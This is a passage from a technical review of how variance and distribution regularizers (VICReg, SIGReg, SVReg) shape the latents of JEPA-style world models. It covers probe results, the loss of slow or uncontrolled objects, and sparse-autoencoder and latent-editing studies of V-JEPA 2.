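VICReg constrains lengths even less. If its embeddings had mean zero and identity covariance, their average squared length would be d, but individual lengths could vary widely or not at all. *Radial-VCReg* (Kuang, Dagade and colleagues, 2026) compared the sorted lengths with those of a chi distribution. The average gap was 17.15 before training, 8.17 after training with VICReg, and 0.79 after training with an added penalty on lengths. VICReg's penalties ignore the mean, so a shift of all the embeddings away from the origin could account for some of the 8.17 gap.

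The added penalty has two parts. One averages ½‖z‖² − (d − 1) log ‖z‖, which is smallest when every length ‖z‖ is √(d − 1). The other rewards gaps between neighbouring sorted lengths, which keeps the lengths from all becoming equal. With a 512-dimensional projector output, the penalty raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 64.2% to 66.0%. With 2,048 dimensions, the gain was 0.3 points, within the variation between runs. A distribution with the correct lengths may not be Gaussian, because its directions can be uneven.

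VICReg's variance floor is not a guarantee either. Dizayee (2026), in *The Standard Deviation in VICReg Buys a Safety Margin*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different weights on the floor, and compared the usual floor under the standard deviation with one under the variance. At a weight of 1, the default in the software library Dizayee built on, both reached about 89.5%. At low weights both collapsed, but at very different points:

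| Weight on the floor | Floor under the standard deviation | Floor under the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | collapses | not run |
| 0.01 | 76.6% | not run |
| 0.3 | 88.2% | collapses |
| 0.4 | not run | 84.8% |
| 1 | 89.6% | 89.5% |

As a coordinate's spread shrinks, the pull between views weakens in proportion. The push from a variance floor weakens at the same rate, so only the weight determines which is stronger. The push from a standard-deviation floor keeps its strength and eventually overcomes the pull, unless the spread falls below √ε = 0.01, where ε is the small constant under the square root. In a single-seed check, raising ε a hundredfold raised the collapse threshold about tenfold, as this explanation predicts.

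These results refine the usual argument for the standard deviation. A variance floor can work, but its safety margin is much smaller than that of a standard-deviation floor. Dizayee also found that the effective rank fell as the weight approached the collapse threshold, so a network can avoid collapse and still use its dimensions poorly.

### The encoder behind the projector

In image models, all these targets usually apply to the projector's output. *λ-JEPA* (Demirel, Dominé et al., 2026) compared that output with the encoder features the projector takes as input. In models trained with VICReg, VISReg or LeJEPA, the output had a high effective rank and the encoder features had a lower one, with the largest gaps for VISReg and LeJEPA.

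They give a small example in which the projected features fill both dimensions although the encoder uses only one. The encoder outputs (X, 0), where X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. A projector that computes (X, |X|) produces two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 2/3 and 2/9, but the second adds no information about the input.

Jing and colleagues found the opposite in SimCLR, where a projector protected the encoder from dimensional collapse. The methods differ, and so do the measures, since Jing and colleagues looked for singular values that fell to zero. In Dizayee's VICReg models, rank also fell further in the projector's output than in the encoder's as the floor weakened. The encoder's rank can therefore be higher or lower than the projector's, so both need to be measured.

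Demirel and colleagues' remedy, SACReg, adds a penalty to the encoder features themselves. For a mean μ and covariance matrix Σ in d dimensions, it is

½ [‖μ‖² + tr Σ − log det(Σ + εI) − d]

Without the small constant ε, each eigenvalue s contributes ½(s − log s − 1) to the penalty. This is 0 at s = 1, about 1.8 at s = 0.01, and grows without limit as s approaches 0. The penalty is computed after averaging the views of each image, so it encourages differences between images. Adding it to the encoder raised the effective rank in all six methods tested on ImageNet-100, and linear-probe accuracy rose as well. The full method, λ-JEPA, applies SACReg to both layers and reached 74.2% on ImageNet with a mid-sized vision transformer after 100 epochs, compared with 69.7% for LeJEPA.

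LeWorldModel uses a projector because the layer normalisation in the encoder's last layer hinders SIGReg. Layer normalisation rescales the 192 coordinates of each frame to mean 0 and variance 1, then applies a learned adjustment. The projector uses batch normalisation instead.

Layer normalisation fixes each vector's length at √192, or about 13.9. This alone restricts the features only mildly, because Gaussian vectors in 192 dimensions have nearly that length anyway. The bigger obstacle is probably that it normalises each frame separately, so frames with nearly identical features stay nearly identical. Batch normalisation subtracts the batch average from each coordinate and divides by its standard deviation across the batch, which magnifies small differences between frames. But it cannot prevent dimensional collapse. The Line batch from the first section passes through it unchanged, so SIGReg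 still has to separate the coordinates.

SIGReg therefore shapes LeWorldModel's features before the projector only indirectly. If the projector is an invertible linear map, an unpenalised linear probe will do equally well before and after it, but variances, distances and single coordinates can differ. If the projector also contains a non-linear step, probe scores can differ too. In their appendix, Maes and colleagues describe a decoder that reconstructs frames from the encoder's output before projection. Its pictures show what that layer contains, which may not be exactly what the planner uses.

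### What to measure instead

A regularizer's name tells a reader which statistics training penalised. It doesn't give the penalty's weight, the layer where it acted or how closely the features matched the target. Measuring the layer of interest on held-out data can fill in much of this:

| What is known about training | What may still be true of the features | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| VICReg | Some coordinates are below the floor; the mean and lengths are far from Gaussian | Mean and standard deviation of each coordinate; distribution of lengths |
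| SIGReg, with a low final penalty | A few dimensions hold most of the variance; length depends on direction | All covariance eigenvalues; average length by category or type of state |
| Regularizer after a projector | The encoder's features fill few dimensions | The same statistics on the encoder's output |
| Batch normalisation | Coordinates copy one another | Correlations between coordinates |

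The full list of eigenvalues is more informative than any single summary. Dizayee, like Demirel and colleagues, reports the effective rank RankMe, which is the exponential of the entropy of the normalised singular values. For the earlier example with eigenvalues 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, RankMe is about 2.7, while the participation ratio is 1.17.

Small samples also lower the measured participation ratio. For n samples from a d-dimensional isotropic Gaussian, it is roughly 1/(1/d + 1/n), so a 192-dimensional latent with this distribution would have a ratio of about 77 with 128 frames and 188 with 10,000. A measured ratio of 77 could come from either severely uneven variance across directions or a small sample. The simplest control is to compute the same statistic on an equal number of random Gaussian vectors.

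## What do probes find in world models trained with different regularizers?

On standard simulated tasks, probes can recover the agent's position from almost every world model. They recover the positions of objects the agent acts on less consistently. With the same regularizer, a linear probe recovered a block's position almost perfectly in one study and not at all in another. The training loss does not show when an object disappears from the latent.

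### LeWorldModel's own probes

Maes and colleagues fitted probes to LeWorldModel and two alternatives, PLDM and DINO-WM. LeWorldModel uses SIGReg. PLDM uses VICReg's penalties, and its inverse dynamics term had a weight of zero, selected in a search over 256 settings. DINO-WM trains only a predictor and takes its features from the pretrained image model DINOv2.

The table gives the correlation between a linear probe's predictions and the true values. In PushT an agent pushes a T-shaped block, in TwoRoom it walks through a door, and in Cube a robot arm moves a cube. Yaw is rotation about the vertical axis.

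| Task and quantity | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT, agent position | 0.974 | 0.955 | 0.977 |
| PushT, block position | 0.986 | 0.938 | 0.997 |
| PushT, block angle | 0.902 | 0.745 | 0.979 |
| TwoRoom, agent position | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.824 |
| Cube, gripper position | 0.991 | 0.974 | 0.996 |
| Cube, cube position | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.991 |
| Cube, gripper yaw | 0.124 | 0.056 | 0.828 |
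| Cube, cube yaw | 0.062 | 0.061 | 0.176 |

A high correlation can hide a poor fit because correlation ignores errors of scale and offset. DINO-WM's correlation for the agent's position in PushT is 0.977, but its mean squared error is 1.888. The true values seem to have variance 1, because probes that recovered no information have errors close to 1, so DINO-WM's R² would be about −0.89. LeWorldModel has a correlation of 0.974 and an error of 0.052, so its R² would be about 0.948, which is close to its squared correlation of 0.949.

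Probes recover most quantities more accurately from LeWorldModel's latent than from PLDM's, and the gap is clearest for the block's angle. A small non-linear probe raises the correlation between the predicted and true angle to 0.990 for LeWorldModel and 0.972 for PLDM, so PLDM's latent also contains the angle but encodes it non-linearly.

Probes can recover the gripper's yaw from DINO-WM's features, so the images must show it. But even non-linear probes on LeWorldModel and PLDM reach correlations of only 0.213 and 0.117, so both encoders largely dropped this information. Probes don't recover the cube's yaw well from any of the models, perhaps because a plain cube looks the same after a quarter turn.

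Good probe scores also didn't guarantee good planning. In TwoRoom, probes recovered the agent's position as well from LeWorldModel as from PLDM, but LeWorldModel reached fewer goals than either alternative.

### The same block in held-out episodes

Ren and colleagues ran the fullest comparison so far, training world models with seven objectives on five tasks: two mazes, arm reaching, Cube and PushT. Within a task, every objective used the same convolutional encoder. They chose each objective's learning rate and regularizer weight by planning success, trained six seeds with those settings, and tested ridge probes on separate episodes.

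The PushT evaluation scores the block's pose (position and angle) separately for frames where the block is resting and frames where it is moving. The resting frames include only moments when the agent is at least 60 pixels from the block, which makes it harder for a probe to guess the block's position from the agent's. The paper's own regularizer is SVReg, and Slow SVReg extends it.

| Objective | Effective dimensions | Agent R² | Resting block R² | Pushed block R² | Planning success |
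|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-gradient | 13.4 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 44.0% |
| Stop-gradient plus SVReg | 14.8 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 76.9% |
| VICReg | 36.9 | 0.90 | −0.57 | −0.28 | 55.0% |
| SIGReg | 24.7 | 0.98 | −0.92 | −0.32 | 60.4% |
| SVReg | 13.0 | 0.97 | −0.27 | 0.08 | 75.0% |
| Slow SVReg | 10.8 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 87.3% |

Probes read the agent best from SIGReg's latent, but they read the resting block worst from it. VICReg's and SIGReg's latents had the most effective dimensions, as measured by participation ratio, and the two lowest block scores. Participation ratio was therefore a poor guide to how well probes could read the block from these models.

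Part of that pattern may be statistical, because fifteen episodes contain few distinct resting poses. If there were 60, an unpenalised probe on 25 features unrelated to the block would score about −0.74 on new episodes, and more features would lower the score further. A score of −0.92 is therefore roughly what we would expect from a latent with no readable block information. However, Slow SVReg scored 0.79 under the same protocol, so the difference in readability is real.

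The scores also depend on training settings. A stop-gradient encoder trained with a learning rate of 0.00001 scored 0.72 for the resting block, compared with 0.20 for the version in the table, although the two planned about equally well (49% and 44%). The search over SIGReg's settings was narrower than for most other objectives, so its −0.92, which comes from one configuration that planned well, may not be the best score it can reach.

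SIGReg sometimes retains information about objects. On Cube, its latent gave the highest R² of the seven (0.59) for the position of an untouched cube, and a linear probe detected contact between the gripper and cube perfectly. VICReg and SVReg lost information about contact in some runs, and SVReg also lost the cube's height in three of its six runs.

### Why a resting block loses out

Ren and colleagues explain the losses with a linear model. With the best linear predictor and no stop-gradient, the prediction loss is the variance in the next latent that the current latent and the action don't explain. An encoder can lower this loss by encoding only what is easy to predict. With a stop-gradient, the target's variance is treated as a constant during each update, so the encoder faces no extra penalty for keeping hard-to-predict content.

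Suppose that one factor of the world evolves as

s′ = φs + κa + ε

where a is the action, with variance 1, and ε is noise. The factor's variance then splits into three shares that add up to 1: φ² carries over from the previous step, α comes from the action, and δ is unpredictable. Now let a latent with a single dimension store factor i, and let a small trace of factor j appear in it. The trace grows when the following expression is positive:

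- without a stop-gradient: δᵢ − δⱼ − (φᵢ − φⱼ)²
- with a stop-gradient: φᵢ(φⱼ − φᵢ)

Suppose the action explains 35% of the variance of an arm with φ = 0.8 and δ = 0.01, and none of the variance of a block with φ = 0.95 and δ of about 0.10. Without a stop-gradient, a trace of the arm grows in a latent that stores the block (0.065), and a trace of the block fades in a latent that stores the arm (−0.11). With a stop-gradient, the trace of the arm fades (−0.14) and the trace of the block grows (0.12), so the latent comes to store the block.

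If the block moves more rarely (φ = 0.99, δ = 0.02), neither factor can displace the other without a stop-gradient, so the encoder keeps whichever it stores first.

The experiments on Cube fit this last case. With SVReg, the latent lost the cube's height in exactly those runs whose random starting encoders revealed it least. Models trained with a stop-gradient from the same starting encoders learned the height. When Ren and colleagues switched from a stop-gradient to SVReg after 20,000 steps, the latent kept the height in every run, but when they switched after 5,000 steps, one run lost it.

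Competition implies that the latent has too few dimensions, which is puzzling for PushT, where five numbers describe the agent and the block and the latent has 128 dimensions. In a linear simulation of an arm and an object, SVReg left the object out of the latent in about half of 20 runs when the latent had three dimensions, and in at most one run when it had more.

A non-linear encoder, unlike a linear one, can fill any number of dimensions with squares, products and other non-linear functions of the agent's position, which are nearly as predictable as the position itself. SIGReg and VICReg's covariance penalty both reward filling dimensions with uncorrelated content, as happened in the lattice-field experiment, which had 16 coordinates for two couplings. This would explain why probes recovered the least about the block from the latents with the most effective dimensions. Training a flexible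 network to predict each latent from the agent's position alone would test this explanation.

### A looser floor and a preference for slow content

SVReg constrains the latent less than VICReg or SIGReg. It draws random unit vectors u and averages the penalty

max(0, 1 − std(z·u))²

The penalty is zero when the standard deviation is at least 1 in every direction, or equivalently when every eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is at least 1. The Line batch from the first section satisfies VICReg's floor but not this one, because it has no spread along (1, −1). Variances may exceed 1 by any amount, coordinates may correlate, and the distribution need not be Gaussian. Checking mixed directions matters in practice. When the floor applied only to single coordinates, planning on Cube succeeded about half the time, and R² for the cube's height stayed below 0.5.

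Slow SVReg adds two parts that favour slow content. The first is a penalty on one eighth of the latent, the slow channels b:

E‖b′ − b‖² / (2 · total variance of b)

This ratio is 0 if the channels never change and 1 if successive frames are unrelated. Dividing by the variance prevents the encoder from lowering the penalty by shrinking the channels. The second part is a gated predictor, which starts from a copy of the current latent:

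ẑ′ = z + c ⊙ f(z, a)

f is the change the network outputs, and c holds one learned gate per dimension, each starting at 0.1. A block at rest is now very easy to predict.

Probes for the resting block in PushT had an average R² of −0.27 with SVReg alone. The average rose to 0.12 with the slow channels added, 0.59 with the gated predictor added, and 0.79 with both. Even with both, the probe failed to recover the block in one run in six.

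The slow channels do not store slow objects. On Cube, the probe for the cube's height gave these channels almost no weight, so an auditor could not find the cube by looking there. A slowness penalty on the whole latent also prevented failures just as well.

Ren and colleagues froze a stop-gradient encoder and trained a small network on its output with SVReg. A linear probe for the resting block reached an R² of 0.72 on the frozen features and 0.89 on the new network's output. Training with SVReg made information about the block easier for the probe to recover but could not have added any, because the new network's only input was the frozen features.

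### City walks: readable without being visible

In the mazes and on PushT, the camera shows the agent from above. Ren and colleagues also trained models on first-person walks through 3D reconstructions of real city blocks and buildings, using video and actions but no positions. On held-out walks, they measured the error of a linear probe for the walker's position and a map score. The map score compares the two leading principal components of the latent with the true positions after the best rotation and scaling, and is 1 for a perfect map.

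| Objective | Position error, main scene | Map score, main scene | Position error, ten other scenes | Map score, ten other scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-gradient | 3.4 m | 0.26 | 5.4 m | 0.10 |
| VICReg | 12.5 m | 0.12 | 5.3 m | 0.13 |
| SIGReg | 2.1 m | 0.30 | 2.1 m | 0.21 |
| SVReg | 5.4 m | 0.54 | 4.1 m | 0.60 |
| Slow SVReg | 1.6 m | 0.88 | 3.1 m | 0.63 |

Across the ten other scenes, probes read the walker's position most accurately from SIGReg's latents, but the leading components of those latents did not form a map. SIGReg's target nearly requires this, since the leading components of an isotropic latent are arbitrary and any two of its 128 directions account for less than 2% of the variance. SVReg lets the variance along some directions rise well above the floor, and in these models those directions encoded the walker's position.

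Which latent is easier to interpret therefore depends on whether the auditor has labels. With a few thousand labelled frames, SIGReg's latent gave the best readings on average. Without labels, Slow SVReg's latent is easier to interpret, because a plot of it shows the layout of the streets and a plot of SIGReg's doesn't.

Latent distances under SIGReg were still informative locally. For each frame, Ren and colleagues found the nearest neighbour in latent space among frames facing more than 90 degrees away. That neighbour was within 5 metres of the original frame in 75% to 89% of cases with SIGReg, SVReg and Slow SVReg, compared with about 10% with a stop-gradient and 4% by chance.

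### Why two studies disagree about one block

The correlation of 0.986 that Maes and colleagues report for the block's position corresponds to an R² of about 0.97. Ren and colleagues also used SIGReg and the same collection of PushT recordings, and got −0.92. Their set-ups differ in many ways:

| | Maes and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Vision transformer | Convolutional network |
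| Latent size | 192 | 128 |
| SIGReg applied to | Each time step separately | All frames in the batch together |
| Training | 10 passes over the data | 50,000 steps of 32 sequences |
| Probe score | All frames together | Resting and pushed block separately |
| Split for the probe | Not described | 15 episodes for fitting, 6 for testing |
| Planning success | 96% | 60.4% |

The probe protocol could account for much of the score. Splitting frames at random would put near-copies of training frames in the test set and inflate the score. A larger fitting set would also help when the latent encodes the block in weak directions. Scoring all frames together includes those where the agent touches the block, and in those frames the block's approximate position can be inferred from the agent's.

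But the models themselves probably differ too. A planner probably could not push the block to its goal 96% of the time if the latent did not encode the block. The planning tests also differed, since Maes and colleagues took start and goal images from training episodes, but that difference seems too small to explain the whole gap.

The encoder type is an unlikely cause. When Maes and colleagues swapped in a convolutional network, planning success only fell to 94%. The latent size is a more likely cause, because their planning success dropped once the latent had fewer than about 184 dimensions. The shorter training may also matter, since Slow SVReg's planning on PushT was still improving at 150,000 steps.

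Running the resting-block probe on LeWorldModel would show how much of the disagreement comes from the probe. For now, neither 0.97 nor −0.92 can be attributed to SIGReg in general.

### A scoreboard instead of a ball

In *MotionJEPA*, Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) trained several world models on a simulated version of Pong, which has a ball, two bats and a scoreboard. Knowing the game's contents makes it easier to see what a latent lacks. Every episode was four frames long and started from a random state, so a probe couldn't infer the bats' state from the ball's. They used large non-linear probes to test whether the latents contained the information at all. The table gives the error relative to guessing the average, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than that guess.

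| Model | Ball | Bats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained encoder | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.115 |
| LeWorldModel, default weight | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 |
| LeWorldModel, tuned weight | 0.163 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| LeWorldModel with a stop-gradient | 0.174 | 0.331 | 0.007 |
| SIGReg over batch and time, tuned | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Inverse dynamics instead of SIGReg | 1.001 | 0.002 | 1.002 |
| MotionJEPA | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

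Training made LeWorldModel's encoder worse than a random one at representing the ball and the bats. Limited capacity does not explain this, because the latent has 192 dimensions and the game has only six positions and scores. The score can have the same effect as the wall layout in Terver and colleagues' navigation task. It differs between episodes but almost never changes within one, so a latent that stores only the score can keep both terms of the loss low.

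Increasing SIGReg's weight largely fixed the problem in Pong, where the best value in the search was 100, more than a thousand times the default of 0.09. The same search did not help in Golf, a game with moving obstacles. The tuned model still lost the obstacles and almost all of the ball's position, but kept the wood texture in the background. Applying SIGReg across time as well as across episodes helped more, because a latent that stays constant within each episode no longer fully satisfies the regularizer.

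In both this case and the PushT results, the encoder kept what was easier to predict, even though in PushT that was the fast agent rather than the slow block. A scoreboard stays the same and the PushT agent follows its recorded actions, so both are easy to predict. The block is harder because it moves only on contact, and predicting a ball requires working out its velocity from earlier frames.

Karmann and colleagues also tracked probe error during training. In a game with a jumping dinosaur, the error for the dinosaur's position fell to about 0.1 after 5,000 steps but returned to 1.0 by 20,000 steps. This reversal was not visible in the training loss. A probe result from early in training can therefore no longer hold by the end.

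The effect also appears outside toy games. In one test, a wood texture that stayed fixed during each episode replaced the plain backgrounds of four standard tasks. On PushT with this background, the linear probe's average error for the agent's position was 131.6 environment units with LeWorldModel and 17.5 with MotionJEPA. LeWorldModel's planning success rate was 4.0%.

### What a spread constraint leaves open

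*The JEPA Paradox in Language* gives a general reason for these failures. Write c for the context from which the model predicts an embedding z. The covariance of z is then the sum of two parts:

Cov(z) = E[Cov(z | c)] + Cov(E[z | c])

The total variance of an embedding coordinate is the variance that the context explains plus the variance that remains once the context is known. SIGReg constrains only the total, so for a coordinate with variance 1, the penalty is the same whether the context explains 0.99 or 0.01. Even an embedding that is pure Gaussian noise matches the target distribution perfectly.

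The paper is about text, where many words can fill the same gap, so a large first part is hard to avoid. It predicts that adding SIGReg to its text model would keep the embeddings spread out without making them predictable from context, but this is still untested.

In a world model without a stop-gradient, the prediction loss discourages the encoder from representing content that the predictor can't predict. This rules out noise but allows any predictable content, such as the score in Pong or the agent in PushT. Nothing in the loss favours encoding the block in PushT over encoding another function of the agent's position.

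Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, prove that the encoder can lose even the things a controller most needs. A simplified case has two factors driven by the same action a:

u′ = 1.2u + a

s′ = 0.5s + a

If no control is applied, u grows without limit, like the angle of a falling pole, while s decays to zero. Suppose s is Gaussian and a one-dimensional latent stores only s, scaled to variance 1. The latent then matches SIGReg's target, and the predictor can compute its next value exactly from the current value and the action. Both terms of the loss are at their minimum, even though the latent contains no direct record of u. No controller that uses only this latent can be guaranteed to stop u from growing.

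### Inverse dynamics

If a spread constraint doesn't determine what the latents encode, another term in the loss has to. One candidate is an inverse dynamics term, which PLDM's original loss included. In the version by Toso and colleagues, a small network learns to predict all H actions in a window of H steps from the latents at the window's start and end.

They prove, for linear systems with sufficiently varied actions, that perfect recovery of the actions prevents the encoder from dropping any direction that the actions can reach within H steps. If the encoder dropped such a direction, two different action sequences would lead from the same first latent to the same last latent, and no network could distinguish them. Perfect recovery also needs at least as many latent dimensions as there are action values to recover, so in practice the term encourages the encoder to keep these directions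 but doesn't guarantee that it will.

In the CartPole experiment, a controller has to balance a pole on a moving cart. A controller based on a linear approximation of the latent dynamics failed in all ten trials when the model used SIGReg and succeeded in all ten when it used inverse dynamics. But a planner that sampled action sequences succeeded in all ten trials with either model. SIGReg's latent must therefore have kept enough information about the pole, and the main difference was how well a local linear model captured its motion. A simulated walking robot controlled by planning travelled 9.15 metres with inverse dynamics and 0.06 metres with SIGReg, using one-step prediction in both cases.

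The weakness of inverse dynamics is that it preserves only information that helps predict the actions. In Pong, it preserved the bats but lost the ball and the score. Karmann and colleagues saw the same problem on the arm-reaching task with wood backgrounds, where the target stays fixed during an episode. A non-linear probe located the target with an average error of 0.052 from LeWorldModel's latent, compared with 0.125 with inverse dynamics.

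MotionJEPA aims to encode everything that moves, whether or not the agent controls it. A second encoder embeds the pixel difference between two successive frames, and SIGReg keeps these embeddings from collapsing. A small network is trained to predict each difference embedding from the latents of the two frames. This part of the loss needs no action labels. If a ball's movement changes the pixels, the latents have to encode where the ball was and where it went.

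Inverse dynamics and MotionJEPA complement each other. On the four tasks with wood backgrounds, average planning success over short distances was 20.4% for LeWorldModel, 77.2% with inverse dynamics, 81.8% with MotionJEPA and 86.4% with both. In PushT, the combined model gave the lowest error for the agent's position, but a linear probe still missed the block's angle by an average of 0.73 radians, or about 42 degrees.

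### Supervising the physical state

The most direct remedy is to specify which quantities the model should keep. In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) began by training LeWorldModel on a task with two balls, one that bounces around by itself and one that moves only when the agent acts. For pairs of frames, they compared the distance between the latents with the distance each ball had moved. The rank correlation was 0.40 for the bouncing ball and −0.0008 for the controlled one, although the latents were clearly spread out.

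That test measures geometry, so the latent could still encode the controlled ball's position in a low-variance direction. But a planner that minimises latent distance to the goal would behave much as if the position were missing.

Their remedy is a small auxiliary network, or head, that must recover the positions and sizes of chosen objects from the latent. If two objects look identical, it's unclear which one the head should list first. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by using a target that ignores order. For objects with bounding boxes b₁, b₂ and so on, and a set of frequencies ω, the target consists of the sums

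Σᵢ cos(ω·bᵢ) and Σᵢ sin(ω·bᵢ)

Adding up the positions themselves would also ignore order, but it can give different scenes the same total. For example, balls at 1 and 3 have the same total as two balls at 2. With ω = 1, these scenes have different cosine sums, −0.45 and −0.83.

The same target also trains the predictor, so that imagined future latents also keep the objects. The head can be removed after training. It has to be shallow because slightly deeper heads brought the problem back, presumably by extracting the positions themselves and leaving the latent unchanged. Zhu and colleagues report large gains in planning success where LeWorldModel had ignored an object, and modest gains elsewhere.

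The head needs object positions or bounding boxes during training, from a simulator or an object detector. This suits an auditor who knows in advance which quantities must stay readable, such as the position of a person near a robot. But a later probe for the same quantities mostly confirms that the supervision worked, and its score is little evidence of how readable unsupervised objects are.

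## What do sparse autoencoders and latent edits show about what features mean?

In joint-embedding models, sparse autoencoders have found a few features that people can tentatively describe, mostly involving hands and objects. Nobody has yet shown that a model's predictions depend on those features, and no study has isolated the effect of the regularizer.

A probe finds only factors that the researcher already had in mind. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions, which people then try to interpret as features. Editing a feature directly shows what else changes with it.

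Most of this research uses V-JEPA 2, a large video model that learns to predict the embeddings of hidden parts of a video. V-JEPA 2 avoids collapse with a stop-gradient and a teacher whose weights are a slow moving average of the student's, so results on it are a baseline but not evidence about explicit regularizers such as VICReg or SIGReg.

### Hands and objects in first-person video

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations* (Tjitrahardja, 2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to V-JEPA 2's representations of 5,000 eight-second clips from Ego4D, a collection of first-person video. In half of the clips, an object changes state, for example in shape or texture. V-JEPA 2 turns each clip into 8,192 vectors, one for each image patch at each of 32 time steps, and each vector has 1,024 numbers. The sparse autoencoder had 16,384 dictionary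 entries, with at most 32 active per vector, and reproduced 71% of the variance in the vectors.

Tjitrahardja first checked whether the sparse codes still contained useful information by training two linear classifiers to detect a state change, one on the sparse codes and one on the original features. Each classifier's score is the probability that it ranks a random clip with a change above a random clip without one. The score was 0.751 for the sparse codes and 0.702 for the original features. This doesn't show that sparse codes are better, because the sparse classifier had sixteen times as many inputs, the two classifiers were trained differently, and the data was split only once.

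To find entries related to the change itself, Tjitrahardja used annotations of the frame in which each change begins. An entry's contrast is its average activation within two time steps of that frame, minus its average in the rest of the clip. Tjitrahardja watched five clips for each of the ten entries with the highest contrast, and kept a description only if the same pattern appeared in all five clips. Five of the ten entries met this criterion. The clearest, entry 3610, was active when a hand repositioned an object or changed its grip on it. Other descriptions were broader, such as a hand approaching an object.

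This procedure makes it easy to find hands, because the clips all came from state changes and the entries peaked close to the moment of change, when a hand is usually touching something anyway. If 80% of such moments show a hand touching something, five chosen at random would all show it about a third of the time. A fair control would mix in random moments from the same part of the clips, without telling the reviewer which were which. Tjitrahardja calls for larger blinded reviews and for experiments that remove an entry and measure the effect.

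The entries don't mark the exact moment of change either. Across 1,000 clips, the strongest rank correlation between the time of an entry's peak and the annotated time was 0.15. With 16,384 entries, chance alone would give a maximum of roughly 0.13.

### Eight symbols for five actions

In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) replaced each V-JEPA 2 feature vector with one of eight symbols. A small network learns eight reference vectors, one per symbol, and gives each feature vector the symbol of the nearest one. Liu applied this to 48 short videos of five activities, including archery, bowling and marching, and identified the most common symbol in each video.

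Only five of the eight symbols were used, and the same one dominated in every activity. It was the main symbol for nearly all archery videos, about 90% of bowling videos and about 70% of marching videos. Liu interprets this to mean that different actions share physical structure, such as gravity and the way bodies move, and that V-JEPA 2 encodes the differences as small shifts. Liu acknowledges that eight symbols may also be too few.

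The symbols say little about the activity. Liu reports 0.036 to 0.117 bits of information about which of two activities a video shows, where 1 bit would settle it. (The symbol shares imply that these figures are in nats, which would make them 0.05 to 0.17 bits.)

Liu also reports p-values of about 0.0001 or lower for the differences between activities. But each activity had only about ten videos, and the difference between archery and bowling is due to one bowling video. The published p-value for that pair matches a test that counts every video sixteen times, once per sampled frame, and Liu concedes that the tests treat parts of the same video as independent. Three of ten marching videos and no archery videos had a different main symbol, and an exact test on those counts gives p = 0.21. So there is no good evidence yet that the symbols mean anything.

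### New combinations of factors

A feature can look meaningful on familiar data but fail when familiar things appear in a new combination. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that features found by both linear probes and sparse autoencoders fail this way when a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions.

Suppose three factors, each between 0 and 1, share a two-dimensional latent, with directions 120 degrees apart:

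z = s₁(1, 0) + s₂(−½, √3/2) + s₃(−½, −√3/2)

At most two factors are active at once. The training data contain s₁ with s₂, and s₂ with s₃, but never s₁ with s₃. We use the linear probe z₁ + z₂/√3 to test whether s₁ is above 0.5. The probe equals s₁ on the first pair and −s₃ on the second. Since −s₃ is never above 0.5, the probe is always right on the training data.

For the new pair, the probe's output is s₁ − s₃. If s₁ = 0.9 and s₃ = 0.8, the output is 0.1, which is wrong. If both factors are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, accuracy drops from 100% to 62.5%.

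The factors can still be recovered from the latent, because the only way to build this point from at most two non-negative factors is with 0.9 of the first and 0.8 of the third. Finding that combination requires a search, which an algorithm called FISTA runs separately for each input. A sparse autoencoder instead produces its code in one step, using a fixed encoder learned from the combinations in its training data. The difference matters more as the number of concepts grows. For a million concepts with 100 active at once, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that a search needs about 920 dimensions and a linear readout about 20,000.

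They tested the argument on synthetic data with 50 to 10,000 factors, withholding some combinations from training. Given the true dictionary, FISTA reached about 97% accuracy on the withheld combinations regardless of the number of factors. When the dictionary also had to be learned, accuracy was 92% with up to 500 factors, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the raw features. Sparse autoencoders did not consistently outperform that probe.

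The dictionaries were the main problem. Running FISTA with a sparse autoencoder's dictionary hardly helped, because many of the dictionary's directions were wrong. With 5,000 factors, the classical dictionary-learning method also failed, and the directions it learned had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones.

They also ran eight text-classification tasks on Gemma-2-2B, a language model. Average accuracy was 95.8% with FISTA and a learned dictionary, 95.6% with a probe on the raw activations, and 94.6% with a sparse autoencoder. They withheld no combinations in these tasks, so the results show only that the search is practical at that scale.

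Nobody seems to have run this test on a joint-embedding encoder. The argument applies most directly to a model like V-JEPA 2, which has to represent many things in 1,024 dimensions. It's less relevant to LeWorldModel on PushT, whose latent has far more dimensions than the task has factors. But a probe can use a shortcut there too, by predicting the block's position from the arm's.

### Moving the arm but not the block

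In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) tried to change the direction of a ball's motion encoded in V-JEPA 2's features. Probes can decode this direction with an R² of 0.97. But shifting the features along a single probe's direction left the decoded motion more than 80 degrees from the target, while a random guess would miss by 90 degrees on average.

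They then looked for further directions by repeatedly fitting a probe, removing its direction from the features and fitting another. After about 40 to 50 rounds, probes could no longer read anything about the motion. Shifting the features along all the probe directions brought the error below 0.5 degrees. A quantity that a probe reads as a single angle can therefore be spread over dozens of directions.

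In August 2026 the blogger orikabeli described a similar attempt on LeWorldModel, which uses SIGReg, in *A weekend trying to teleport objects in Yann LeCun's world model*. Orikabeli ran the experiment on a laptop and scored it on ten frames, so the results are suggestive at best.

orikabeli edited the encoder's activations for PushT frames. Small networks, trained beforehand to read the positions of the arm and the block and the block's angle, showed what each edit had changed. A good edit changes one reading and leaves the others alone.

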